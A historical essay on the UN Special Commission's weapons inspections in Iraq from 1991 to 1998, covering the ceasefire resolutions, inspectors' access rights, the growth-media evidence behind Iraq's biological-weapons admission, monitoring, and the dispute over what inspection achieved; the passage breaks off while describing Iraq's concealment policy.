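# UNSCOM and the limits of imposed weapons inspection in Iraq, 1991–1998

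## The ceasefire terms and the commission created to enforce them

The UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM worked in Iraq until December 1998 alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear work. Iraq had no real choice but to accept both. *Iraq*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called UNSCOM "the most intrusive verification regime ever devised". Iraq hid weapons from it, destroyed many in secret, and in 1998 stopped cooperating altogether. The inspectors left on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British forces began to bomb. People who know the case well still disagree about what the inspections had achieved and why they ended.

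### How the war ended

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Within days the Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, and in November it authorised other states to use force. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq from mid-January 1991 and then drove its army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition suspended its attack on 28 February, but its troops still held part of southern Iraq, the trade ban still applied, and the Council had yet to set the terms of a formal ceasefire.

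The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687* on 3 April 1991. Much of the resolution concerns the border with Kuwait, stolen property, missing prisoners and compensation for war damage. Section C deals with weapons, and the Council gave its reasons for that section in the preamble. Iraq had used chemical weapons (against Iran and against its own Kurds) and had threatened to use them again. It had fired ballistic missiles in "unprovoked attacks", chiefly at Israeli and Saudi cities. Several governments also had reports that it was seeking material for a nuclear bomb, in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

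Freeing Kuwait did not rid Iraq of these weapons. The coalition governments had told the Council that they meant to bring their troops home as soon as possible, so the Council turned to inspection, rather than occupation, to remove the weapons.

The resolution passed by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind a state without that state's consent, but paragraph 33 still made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq's acceptance. Iraq accepted on 6 April, and the UN Security Council's records describe the acceptance as "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions". Five days later the Council's president confirmed that the ceasefire was in effect. Iraq could not negotiate the inspection clauses first, as a state joining an arms control treaty can, or withdraw later, as such a state usually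 can.

### What Iraq had to give up

Paragraph 8 banned chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The ban also covered stocks of chemical and biological agents, components, and every facility for research, development, support or manufacture, as well as major missile parts and the plants that repaired or produced them. Paragraph 12 imposed a similar ban on nuclear weapons and any material usable in them.

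The 150-kilometre limit banned the Soviet-made Scud-B, which has a range of about 300 kilometres, and the Al Hussein, an Iraqi derivative with a range of 650. Iraq could still build shorter-range missiles, so it could keep a legal missile industry whose engineers and test stands would need monitoring.

Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything on the list. On 18 April, within the deadline, it declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles. It also said it had no biological weapons programme, but admitted four years later that this was untrue.

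The Secretary-General had 45 days to present a plan, which had to provide for Iraq to hand over its weapons within 45 days of the Council's approval. If everyone had kept to the schedule, Iraq would have finished handing them over about three months after the vote.

The Council divided the work by type of weapon. UNSCOM took chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA took nuclear weapons with UNSCOM's help. Only the IAEA already existed, and its inspectors had been visiting declared nuclear sites in Iraq for years. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by the staff of UNSCOM's successor body, shows that UNSCOM had no existing inspection system to build on. The treaty banning biological weapons had none, diplomats were still negotiating the treaty on chemical weapons, and no treaty covered missiles, so UNSCOM had to invent its procedures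 as it went. UNSCOM also had to designate any site Iraq had not declared before the IAEA could inspect it, even though the IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work.

### Paragraph 22

The Council's main means of persuasion was the trade ban, and it split the ban into two parts with different exits. Under paragraph 21 it would review the restrictions on selling goods *to* Iraq every sixty days, in the light of the "policies and practices" of the Iraqi government. That standard is about as open as a standard can be. (Medicine was exempt already, and the resolution exempted food as well.)

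Paragraph 22 covered Iraqi exports, which in practice meant oil, and set narrower conditions. The Council had to approve a programme for the compensation fund and agree that Iraq had "completed all actions contemplated" in paragraphs 8 to 13, the disarmament paragraphs. Once both conditions were met, the ban on Iraqi exports and the related financial restrictions would "have no further force or effect".

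Read on its own, the clause trades oil for disarmament. It doesn't mention Iraq's other conduct or who governed the country. But the exchange required the Council's agreement, which any of the five permanent members could withhold. One of the main disputes in later years was whether Iraq had been promised anything it could count on. The clause also covers more than disarmament, because paragraph 10, one of the six paragraphs it refers to, obliged Iraq never to rebuild the prohibited weapons and called for a plan to monitor it indefinitely.

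### Where the access rights came from

Resolution 687 obliged Iraq to accept "urgent, on-site inspection" of the places it declared and any others that UNSCOM named. The resolution did not specify what inspectors could do when they arrived at a site, but three later documents did.

The first was an exchange of letters in May 1991. On 6 May the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent Iraq a list of twelve rights, which the United Nations legal yearbook for 1991 prints in full. Inspectors could enter and leave the country freely and travel within it without notice. They had "unimpeded access to any site or facility", above or below ground, and could inspect any number of sites at once. They could copy any record, interview people, install equipment, take photographs from the ground or the air, and take samples out of Iraq for analysis. Lesser provisions included freedom from censorship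 for the inspectors' private mail.

Iraq for its part had to supply premises free of charge and keep the inspectors safe. Its foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, agreed to all this in a single paragraph dated 17 May. (The UN's own chronology has the agreement in force from the 14th.)

One clause in the letters required UNSCOM or the IAEA to tell Iraq when an inspection was starting, which site it concerned and who was leading it. This could have made surprise inspections impossible, but according to UNMOVIC, inspectors usually named the site only when they arrived.

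The second document followed within three months, because Iraq had already begun to obstruct. In late June Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* (1991), adopted unanimously on 15 August, condemned Iraq's breaches and set out nine demands. Some of them repeated the letters with the Council's full authority behind them, above all "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles. Others went further:

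- Iraq had to stop concealing, moving or destroying anything connected with the banned programmes.
- UNSCOM and the IAEA could fly aeroplanes and helicopters throughout the country without interference.
- Iraq had to halt all nuclear activity, apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.
- It had to provide "full, final and complete disclosure" of its weapons programmes, a phrase that became the title of a whole series of Iraqi declarations, each revising the one before.

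Although the resolution was meant to disarm Iraq, it barred Iraq from destroying weapons by itself, because UNSCOM had to account for them and nobody else would have counted the ones Iraq destroyed alone.

The third document, UN Security Council *Resolution 715* (1991), adopted on 11 October, approved two plans for ongoing monitoring, one run by UNSCOM and one by the IAEA, and set no end date. A pesticide factory can be converted to make nerve agent, and a vaccine factory to make anthrax. Iraq's main chemical weapons plant had been called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. Because of this risk, Iraq had to report regularly on civilian as well as military sites that it could misuse. Inspectors could visit any of them at any time without warning, and would use cameras and tags to monitor them between visits. The resolution also called for a system to track sales to Iraq of dual-use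 goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses, but the Council did not approve that system until March 1996.

During the UN Security Council debate on these plans, an opponent described them as "a new type of occupation" by remote control and warned other countries that they could be next. The Iraqi government called the plans unlawful and refused to recognise them for two years. Full monitoring could begin only after Iraq accepted Resolution 715 on 26 November 1993.

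### Declare, verify, destroy

The Council's resolutions laid down three steps. Iraq would declare all the weapons and weapons plants it had or had once had, UNSCOM would check the declaration, and the weapons and plants would then be destroyed, removed or rendered harmless under international supervision. UNSCOM's own report of January 1999 describes this process most clearly. Two ambassadors asked the Council to circulate the report to all UN members (Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter dated 27 January 1999*).

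Because the process began with Iraq's declaration, Iraq bore the burden of proof. It had to give an account that UNSCOM could confirm, while UNSCOM did not have to show that Iraq was hiding something. Paragraph 22 required a positive finding that Iraq had "completed" its obligations, so a search that found nothing was not enough. Most arms control inspection, as SIPRI points out, presumes that the state is complying, but the Council made no such presumption about Iraq.

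Inspectors tracked Iraq's weapons by calculating a material balance. They took the number of weapons Iraq had made or imported and subtracted those it had used, those destroyed and those they had found. Anything left over was unaccounted for. Iraq declared, for example, that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas shortly after the war, and UNSCOM found no trace of them. Under the Council's rule, the missing shells counted as an Iraqi failure, though a court trying Iraq for possessing them would presumably have acquitted it. Iraq replied that the gas would have decayed long ago anyway. But UNSCOM recovered a dozen similar shells at a former storage site in 1997 and 1998, and the mustard in them was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

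In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden of proof by declaring that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or announce that Iraq had disarmed. UNSCOM refused, saying that Iraq controlled "access to the most fundamental information". If inspectors had to prove the case without that information, a state could pass inspection by hiding its weapons well. This argument is hard to rebut, and the text of the resolutions supports it.

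The rule was nonetheless harsher than it sounds. A state that had destroyed its weapons in secret, as Iraq did with many of them in the summer of 1991, might have no way of proving it. No one defined how complete an account had to be, either. In June 1998 UNSCOM gave Iraq a shorter list of "priority issues", mostly about missing weapons. In its January 1999 report, UNSCOM noted that even a full answer to every one of them would not amount to a full accounting, and left open whether it would ever pursue the rest.

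The balances were also less reliable than they looked. They often started from Iraq's declared total, which, according to the report, UNSCOM had not verified in every case. For biological weapons, UNSCOM could not draw up a balance because it did not trust the figures on either side.

### The commission itself

UNSCOM was a subsidiary organ of the Security Council, and its executive chairman reported to the Council rather than to the UN bureaucracy. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, held the post from April 1991 until mid-1997, when Richard Butler of Australia took over. Strictly speaking, the "Commission" was a panel of 21 people from 21 countries, including the Council's five permanent members. The panel met about twice a year to discuss policy, while the chairman and his staff ran the operation. According to an analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the Council set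 broad guidelines and left UNSCOM to carry them out as it saw fit.

In its first months, UNSCOM had barely a dozen officers and experts at its New York headquarters. By 1998 it had just over 60 there, about 40 of them on loan from governments, and up to 100 more people in Baghdad. It assembled an inspection team for each mission. More than a thousand people from over 40 countries served on these teams, drawn largely from national defence laboratories and from the experts advising on the chemical weapons talks in Geneva. Each team met in Bahrain, trained for a few days, flew to Iraq and then went home. Most members took part in only one or two inspections, but a small core did many. According to the United Nations fact sheet on UNSCOM, the commission had fielded more than 250 missions by the end of 1998.

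Governments usually paid the salaries of the staff they lent to UNSCOM, which covered travel and daily expenses. This allowed inspections to begin within weeks, with specialists the UN could not have hired that quickly. But it was sometimes difficult to show that these staff answered only to UNSCOM, as UNMOVIC acknowledges in its history, and UNMOVIC later put nearly all of its own staff on UN contracts.

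Funding was a recurring worry for UNSCOM, which cost about $25–30 million a year in cash. Governments also contributed aircraft, equipment and staff worth roughly twice that. None of the cash came from UN members' regular dues, because some members opposed this, and the Council decided that Iraq should pay instead. But Iraq rejected the Council's early offer to let it sell some oil, which would have covered the bill, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi bank assets and donations. In October 1996 Ekéus warned that he would have to start closing down the operation in January. The oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell limited amounts of oil to buy food and medicine, saved it. Exports began that December, and UNSCOM and the IAEA together received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds. The Washington Institute describes UNSCOM as financially independent, which seems to overstate its independence before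 1997.

UNSCOM's Baghdad office was first in the Sheraton Hotel. In 1994 UNSCOM opened the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, which housed the resident inspectors, a chemical laboratory and the staff who ran the cameras. For transport, UNSCOM had two aeroplanes based in Bahrain and a helicopter unit inside Iraq. The helicopter unit also inspected sites from the air. Iraq kept the helicopters out for three months in 1991. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, to photograph sites. Iraqi officials called it a spy plane and demanded its removal several times.

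### What UNSCOM lacked

UNSCOM had no force of its own, so any military action had to come from member states. The May 1991 letters made Iraq largely responsible for the inspectors' safety, so they relied on the government they were investigating for protection. If guards kept a gate shut, the chief inspector could film, wait and telephone headquarters in New York. The chairman could then report to the Council, which could condemn Iraq, threaten it or do nothing.

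UNSCOM also had no intelligence service. In late 1991 Ekéus's office set up an Information Assessment Unit to combine information from governments with published material and the inspectors' own findings. According to UNMOVIC, its files on Iraq's weapons eventually became more extensive than any other single collection. But UNSCOM owned no satellites and relied on two governments that shared satellite and aerial images case by case. It also relied on national laboratories to test its samples, sometimes with only one laboratory testing a given sample. This dependence later contributed to the charge that some of those governments were using the inspectors for their own purposes.

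Finally, UNSCOM could not lift sanctions. Ekéus or Butler could report that Iraq had met its obligations on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA could do the same for its nuclear obligations, but the decision under paragraph 22 belonged to the Council. The officials who had to ask Iraq for its secrets therefore had no authority to offer anything in return.

### The eight years in outline

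Most of the dates below come from the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, which runs to July 1998. Later dates come from UNMOVIC's history and from ABC 17 News' *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 April 1991 | The Council adopts Resolution 687; Iraq accepts it three days later |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq makes its first declaration and denies having a biological weapons programme |
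| 9 June 1991 | UNSCOM begins its first chemical weapons inspection |
| Summer 1991 | Iraq secretly destroys many undeclared weapons |
| 15 August 1991 | The Council adopts Resolution 707 |
| September 1991 | Iraq holds nuclear inspectors in a car park for four days over seized documents |
| 11 October 1991 | The Council adopts Resolution 715 |
| 19 March 1992 | Iraq admits to undeclared missiles and chemical weapons, most of them already destroyed |
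| July 1992 | Iraq keeps inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture |
| 19 January 1993 | American, British and French aircraft strike southern Iraq; Iraq lets UNSCOM flights resume |
| 26 November 1993 | Iraq accepts Resolution 715 |
| June 1994 | UNSCOM finishes destroying large stocks of chemical agents |
| October 1994 | Iraq threatens to end cooperation and moves troops towards Kuwait, then backs down |
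| 1 July 1995 | Iraq admits to an offensive biological weapons programme |
| 8 August 1995 | Hussein Kamel, former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan; Iraq then hands over hidden documents |
| May–June 1996 | UNSCOM supervises the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant |
| 1 July 1997 | Butler succeeds Ekéus |
| 13 November 1997 | Iraq expels UNSCOM's American staff; they return on 21 November after Russian mediation |
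| 23 February 1998 | Secretary-General Kofi Annan and Iraq agree special rules for eight presidential sites |
| 5 August 1998 | Iraq suspends cooperation with UNSCOM |
| 31 October 1998 | Iraq halts all of UNSCOM's remaining work |
| 16 December 1998 | Butler withdraws the inspectors; Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing, begins |

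## The view that imposed inspection disarmed Iraq

In April 1997, in his last report to the Security Council as UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus wrote that "not much is unknown" about the banned weapons capabilities Iraq still had. Responsible Statecraft's *This diplomat tried to tell us Saddam didn't have WMD* (2023) quotes the line in an account of his later attempt to prevent the 2003 war. About ten years after that war he went further, telling UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that his greatest disappointment was the lack of credit for "the complete disarmament of Iraq".

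Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA until 1997 and later headed UNMOVIC, defends the record more cautiously. So does Ron Cleminson, a Canadian who inspected for UNSCOM and became an UNMOVIC commissioner. All three took part in the work they were judging, which is a reason to check their claims against the figures. They argue that inspectors uncovered secret programmes and saw most of the weapons destroyed, and that monitoring and trade controls then kept Iraq from starting again.

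### The nuclear discoveries of 1991

Before the war the IAEA inspected Iraq under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, at the sites it had declared, and found nothing seriously wrong. They missed an entire weapons programme, as a 2021 article in The Conversation noted. Iraq was producing uranium compounds, developing several ways to enrich them and doing design work on a bomb, much of it in places safeguards inspectors never visited.

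Safeguards were also weak at the declared sites. Iraq had highly enriched fuel for its research reactors, and inspectors could confirm at long intervals that the fuel was still there, but they couldn't stop Iraq from seizing it. In August 1990 Iraq began a crash programme to seize the fuel and build a single missile warhead. In an interview on leaving UNSCOM, published in Arms Control Today as *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* (1997), Ekéus estimated that Iraq could have had a couple of usable nuclear weapons well before 1995 if the Council had not intervened.

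Resolution 687 allowed inspectors to visit sites Iraq had not declared. In late June 1991 an IAEA team under David Kay asked to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where intelligence suggested that Iraq was storing enrichment equipment. Guards kept the team out for several days, and by the time it got in, the equipment was gone. On 28 June the team went to a military transport depot near Fallujah, where Iraqi officers again refused to open the gate. Inspectors then saw lorries leaving by another exit. They followed the convoy and photographed its loads while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

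The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium ions with large magnets to separate the lighter isotope, which is needed for a bomb, from the heavier one. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then given them up as inefficient, so few people were looking for them in 1991. Iraq admitted its enrichment work in July. According to the United Nations chronology, inspectors later seized the equipment and had it destroyed.

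Kay returned in September to search for documents. In a building in Baghdad his team found many documents about the weapons programme, and Iraqi officials took some of them away. The inspectors found more at a second building and refused to hand them over. Iraq would not let them leave with the papers, so more than forty people spent four days in the car park beside their vehicles, talking to reporters by satellite telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq: A Chronology of UN Inspections* records that Iraq gave way only after the Security Council threatened to act. The documents included evidence that Iraq had worked on a bomb design, which it had denied.

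Blix gave a different account in a June 2003 interview with Pomper and Kerr, in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, saying that Kay "had no notion of their nuclear program". He gave the credit to Maurizio Zifferero, the head of the IAEA's Iraq team, who had traced the programme through painstaking research, and to long discussions with Jafar Dhia Jafar, a senior official of Iraq's atomic energy commission. There is some professional rivalry in this, but the two accounts are broadly compatible. The lorries and the documents made denial impossible, and the interviews then filled in the details.

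The best evidence that the new access rights mattered is that the IAEA had inspected Iraq for years without finding its nuclear weapons programme, then found it within months once inspectors could go anywhere. The comparison isn't perfect, because Iraq had also just lost a war and foreign intelligence services were now telling inspectors where to look. Even with its new rights, the IAEA missed the crash programme. Blix conceded that the agency knew nothing of it until Iraq released documents in 1995. By then the reactor fuel had left the country.

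### The count in 1999

The most authoritative tally came after UNSCOM had left Iraq. In January 1999 the Security Council asked Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, to chair a panel on the state of Iraqi disarmament. Its twenty members met for about two weeks and adopted their report on 27 March. It was published as Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, and gives these figures:

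| Programme | Destroyed, removed or accounted for | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most known components of the weapons programme gone by the end of 1992; all weapon-usable material removed by February 1994 | Some technical documents; foreign help; proof that Iraq had abandoned the programme |
| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported missiles; all declared mobile launchers; 56 fixed launch sites; 73 to 75 of 75 declared chemical and biological warheads | Seven missiles made in Iraq; 50 conventional warheads; propellant |
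| Chemical | Over 88,000 munitions, filled and empty; over 600 tonnes of agent; some 4,000 tonnes of precursors (ingredients for agent); some 980 key pieces of production equipment | 550 mustard shells; 500 aerial bombs; the history of the nerve agent VX |
| Biological | The Al-Hakam plant; some 60 pieces of equipment from three other sites; some 22 tonnes of growth media | A credible account of the whole programme |

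The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", although important elements remained unresolved. It also reported a possible "point of impasse", meaning that further investigation by the same methods was yielding less and less.

The panel relied on briefings from UNSCOM and the IAEA and some documents from Iraq, rather than doing its own count. Several of its members, including Cleminson and UNSCOM's deputy chairman Charles Duelfer, had worked on the inspections. But it also included nationals of all five permanent members of the Council, whose governments agreed on little about Iraq by 1999. Russia and China had been pressing to close the files and the United States and Britain to keep them open, so a verdict that all their nationals could accept deserves some weight.

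The totals still need care because they differ between sources. UNSCOM had reported destroying just over 28,000 chemical munitions by mid-1995, while Cleminson writes that Iraq handed over more than 40,000. Amorim's figure of 88,000 covers every munition whose destruction UNSCOM had either supervised or been able to certify, which presumably explains much of the difference.

"Bulk" is also a better measure for missiles than for biological agents. If 817 of 819 missiles are gone, the remaining two are a small problem, but a laboratory can grow a new stock of a biological agent from a tiny sample. The panel warned that Iraq still had the knowledge and ordinary equipment to make such agents "quickly and in volume".

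Detection played a smaller part in this than one might suppose, according to Blix, who told Pomper and Kerr that UNSCOM "hardly ever" found a weapon that Iraq had really concealed. Iraq had declared either the weapons or the sites, and UNSCOM had dealt with the vast majority before the end of 1994. After that it mostly destroyed equipment that it had linked to past weapons production. Ekéus, by contrast, counts the exposure of secret programmes among UNSCOM's main successes. The two claims are compatible, since inspectors can expose a programme without finding a hidden weapon, but they imply different things about inspection. On Blix's account, it worked mainly by making Iraq declare things and then ensuring that they were destroyed.

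### Seventeen tonnes of growth media

The biological programme best supports Ekéus's version. Iraq had admitted only to a small research effort with ten staff. UNSCOM found no biological weapons and no documents proving a larger programme, so its experts examined what Iraq had bought.

Growing bacteria in quantity requires growth media, which are mixtures of nutrients. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, and a weapons plant would use large amounts to grow anthrax, so buying growth media does not by itself prove that a country is making weapons. UNSCOM set out its reasoning in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* of 10 April 1995.

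Iraq had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of complex growth media in 1988 alone. The buyer was an import office attached to the organisation that ran Iraq's military biological research, though Iraq said the office was buying for the Ministry of Health. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four or five years, in which time the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms.

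The packaging was also wrong for hospital use. Opened media spoil quickly, so hospitals normally buy packs of between 100 grams and a kilogram, but these had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The media did not include the types that hospitals use most, though some were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left some 17 tonnes missing. (Some later accounts call the missing 17 tonnes biological agent. They were nutrients, and neither the weight nor the danger of the agent one could grow from them is the same.)

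Iraq said that an official had made a one-off mistake over quantities and packaging. It said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters destroyed them all after the war, along with the paperwork. No drums had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had tried to resupply the looted hospitals, although tonnes of the same media were in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, so the mistake would have had to happen more than once. The Ministry of Health had gone on buying its usual small packs through its own import office.

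UNSCOM had evidence besides the growth media. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains known to suit weapons. Iraq had bought a dryer that could make particles of 1 to 10 thousandths of a millimetre, a size that spreads agent efficiently but is of no use for the pesticide Iraq said it was making. Al-Hakam, supposedly an animal feed plant, had been designed with expensive air filters of the kind used to contain dangerous microbes. UNSCOM did not claim proof, but concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to make biological agents.

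On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to Ekéus that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al-Hakam. UNSCOM had therefore extracted the central admission five weeks before Hussein Kamel, whose defection many people credit with exposing the programme, left Baghdad on 7 August. Jonathan Tucker, who inspected biological sites for UNSCOM in 1995, made this argument at a briefing published as the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*. He thought exposing Iraq's lies may even have helped to cause the defection by setting senior Iraqi officials against one another.

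Iraq's admission was incomplete, because it still denied putting the agents into weapons until after Kamel left. Iraq also chose when to make it. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had told Ekéus in late May that Iraq would deal with the biological question in late June if UNSCOM helped to close the other files. UNSCOM then gave the Council a fairly favourable report on missiles and chemical weapons, and Aziz cited its positive elements when he announced that Iraq would now talk. Bargaining explains the date of the admission better than the calculation does, but without the calculation Iraq would have had no reason to raise the subject.

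UNSCOM's experts strongly suspected that even in its next account, the draft declaration of July 1995, Iraq had adjusted the figures for agent production and media consumption to explain the missing drums.

The method worked much less well as the gap narrowed. By the end, the Commonwealth Institute reports, about 2,160 kilograms of growth media were still in dispute. This included 520 kilograms of yeast extract, less than 11 per cent of the amount UNSCOM had destroyed in 1996. A shortfall that small might have been a bookkeeping error, unlike the seventeen missing tonnes that had exposed a lie. UNSCOM calculated in 1999 that Iraq could have made three times as much anthrax as it had declared, but MERIP (2003), a publication on Middle Eastern affairs, points out that this assumed Iraq had wasted none of its media and run its equipment without a break. Inspectors had also confirmed that Iraq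 burned and buried media near Al-Hakam, though they could not tell how much.

### How monitoring worked and what it cost

Ekéus and Cleminson largely credit monitoring for what Iraq did not do after 1991. UNSCOM began with a baseline inspection of each site that Iraq could misuse. Inspectors listed the equipment, tagged the important pieces and wrote a protocol for monitoring the site. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months and ask permission to move tagged items.

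The resident teams in Baghdad then checked each site against its file. In *Shifting Priorities*, Ekéus told Scoblic and Rice (2000) what a typical visit involved. The inspectors knew the building and the staff. They compared incoming raw materials with outgoing products, went through the machines one by one, and asked for an explanation if an engineer was missing or a new one had appeared.

Each type of weapon needed a different version of this:

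- For missiles, UNSCOM tagged Iraq's permitted short-range missiles and examined a random tenth of them three times a year, to make sure that nobody had extended their range. By mid-1994 it also had 41 cameras at 15 sites.
- For chemical weapons, it installed automatic air samplers at production sites and analysed the samples in Baghdad. It inspected pesticide and petrochemical plants, and workshops that could make corrosion-resistant vessels.
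- For biological weapons, it had to cover about 80 sites, thirteen of them breweries, distilleries and dairies.

The IAEA ran a parallel system for nuclear work. Its inspectors used UNSCOM's helicopters to take water samples from rivers across the country, looking for traces of nuclear activity. By 1997, according to Arms Control Today, UNSCOM had some 150 cameras sending pictures to its Baghdad centre, and about 20 scientists and engineers there carried out the daily inspections. Once the Council approved tracking dual-use sales, inspectors could also look for the goods when they arrived.

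The system did detect some violations. In June and July 1995 the chemical team found that Iraq had moved four major pieces of tagged equipment at two sites and was using them without permission. Iraq put them back after UNSCOM ordered it to. UNSCOM's October 1995 report, *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (United Nations, 1995), describes the incident.

All this cost little money. UNSCOM estimated that the whole commission, not just monitoring, needed about $105 million from its creation to the end of 1995. Even so, in April 1995 it was $13 million short for the year.

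Monitoring also caused few clashes. UNSCOM reported "full cooperation" in setting the system up, during the same months that Iraq was lying to it about anthrax. According to Ekéus, the confrontations came from searches of undeclared sites, while visits to familiar factories threatened nobody. This makes monitoring's record of cooperation less impressive than it looks. Amorim's panel noted that UNSCOM had not designed monitoring to find hidden weapons. UNSCOM had assumed that Iraq would first disclose everything, so inspectors would only have to watch for new work.

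Al-Hakam is an awkward example for this view. In early 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras at the plant and inspectors visited it often, while Iraq still claimed that the plant made animal feed. The cameras could not show what the plant had produced in 1990, but Iraq could hardly have resumed production in front of them, which monitoring was meant to prevent.

Inspection was one of several restraints on Iraq. In the Arms Control Association's *What Happened to Saddam's Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2003), Cleminson lists sanctions, UN control of Iraq's oil revenue and naval patrols alongside import monitoring, and argues that these measures "in combination" prevented any significant revival. He is probably right, so cameras and visits alone cannot be credited with keeping Iraq disarmed. Without free use of its oil money, Iraq would have had trouble buying equipment such as fermenters even if no one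 had been monitoring its factories.

### Four years of deception

Critics answer that Iraq fooled UNSCOM for four years, about chemical weapons and missiles as well as the biological programme.

UNSCOM's reports from the summer of 1995 show how far Iraq had deceived the inspectors. Ekéus told the Council in June, in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), that the remaining doubts about missiles and chemical weapons were "no longer significant" for judging whether Iraq had given up those capabilities. Two months later Iraq began to release documents that overturned its earlier account of its chemical weapons. Iraq had declared its VX work to be a failed laboratory project that lasted about a year and a half, but UNSCOM now concluded that the work had run from 1985 to 1990 and reached industrial scale. UNSCOM also found at least $100 million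 of undeclared purchases by Iraq's main chemical weapons organisation, and could no longer rule out a hidden stock of VX.

Ekéus had not asked the Council to lift the oil ban in June, and he had insisted that the question of Iraq's biological weapons was still open. But if Iraq had given a more convincing explanation for its growth media, he might well have certified its chemical disarmament without understanding it.

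Defenders of the inspections reply that Iraq deceived UNSCOM about its past weapons programmes but still failed to keep its weapons. Blix said the documents released in 1995 were historically valuable but "did not lead anybody to a new weapon that was hidden". According to UNIDIR's *After Non-Detection, What* (2003), sceptics had treated Iraq as "Exhibit A" in the case against inspection for more than a decade. Seven months after the 2003 invasion toppled Saddam Hussein's government, searchers had found no significant evidence of the weapons that sceptics had relied on for their case.

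Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued at the 2002 briefing that UNSCOM succeeded early on partly because Saddam believed he could hide what he had. That belief may have given him less reason to keep the inspectors out.

The reply is strong about the outcome, but it does not show that inspectors caused it, since Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret. It also relies on knowledge that nobody at UNSCOM had at the time. Ekéus later told UNA-UK that by 1998 "we were certain" that Iraq's banned capabilities were gone. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statements. In mid-1997 he believed that Iraq was still trying to keep high-quality biological agents, some VX and the means to make missiles. In February 2000 he told Scoblic and Rice that he saw no large stocks, but that he did not think UNSCOM had been "100 percent successful". The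 inspectors had come much closer to disarming Iraq than they knew, but while they were in the country they could not tell the Council that disarmament was complete.

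## The view that a determined state can defeat unlimited access

Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus in 1997, thought Iraq had outwitted the inspectors for years and might still be doing so. David Kay, who had led the nuclear searches of 1991, argued much the same. So did Scott Ritter, a former American marine who ran many of UNSCOM's searches for hidden material. Ritter resigned in August 1998, complaining that the Council and the United States no longer backed those searches. He later reversed his view of what Iraq still had. In 2002 American sceptics such as Vice President Dick Cheney used a similar argument against relying on inspectors again.

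The argument is that Resolution 687 let inspectors enter any building in Iraq but gave them no way of knowing which ones to search. The Iraqi government knew where it had put prohibited items and could move them. It also employed the witnesses and kept the records. Inspectors with unlimited legal access could therefore search for years, find nothing and learn very little. Even the growth-media calculation fits this view, since UNSCOM relied partly on information from foreign suppliers, which Iraq could not alter.

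### What Iraq decided to hide

UNSCOM described Iraq's concealment in an annex to its January 1999 report, which is part of the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). After the war, the Iraqi presidency collected reports on the weapons its armed forces still had. A high-level committee that included Tariq Aziz then decided to declare only some of those weapons.

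UNSCOM inferred the policy from Iraq's actions. Iraq handed over its least modern weapons first. It kept production equipment and the technical documents it would need to start again, and it concealed its VX project, its home-built long-range missiles and its entire biological programme. Iraq later supported this inference by acknowledging that it had limited its 1991 declarations in order to keep weapons. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) put the share held back at two thirds of the working long-range missiles, more than half of the chemical weapons and all of the biological ones.

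An Iraqi document shows what this meant at Al-Atheer, the centre where Iraq planned to design and build a nuclear weapon. In April 1991 the committee told the staff to remove the evidence, hide documents, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and practise with mock inspections.

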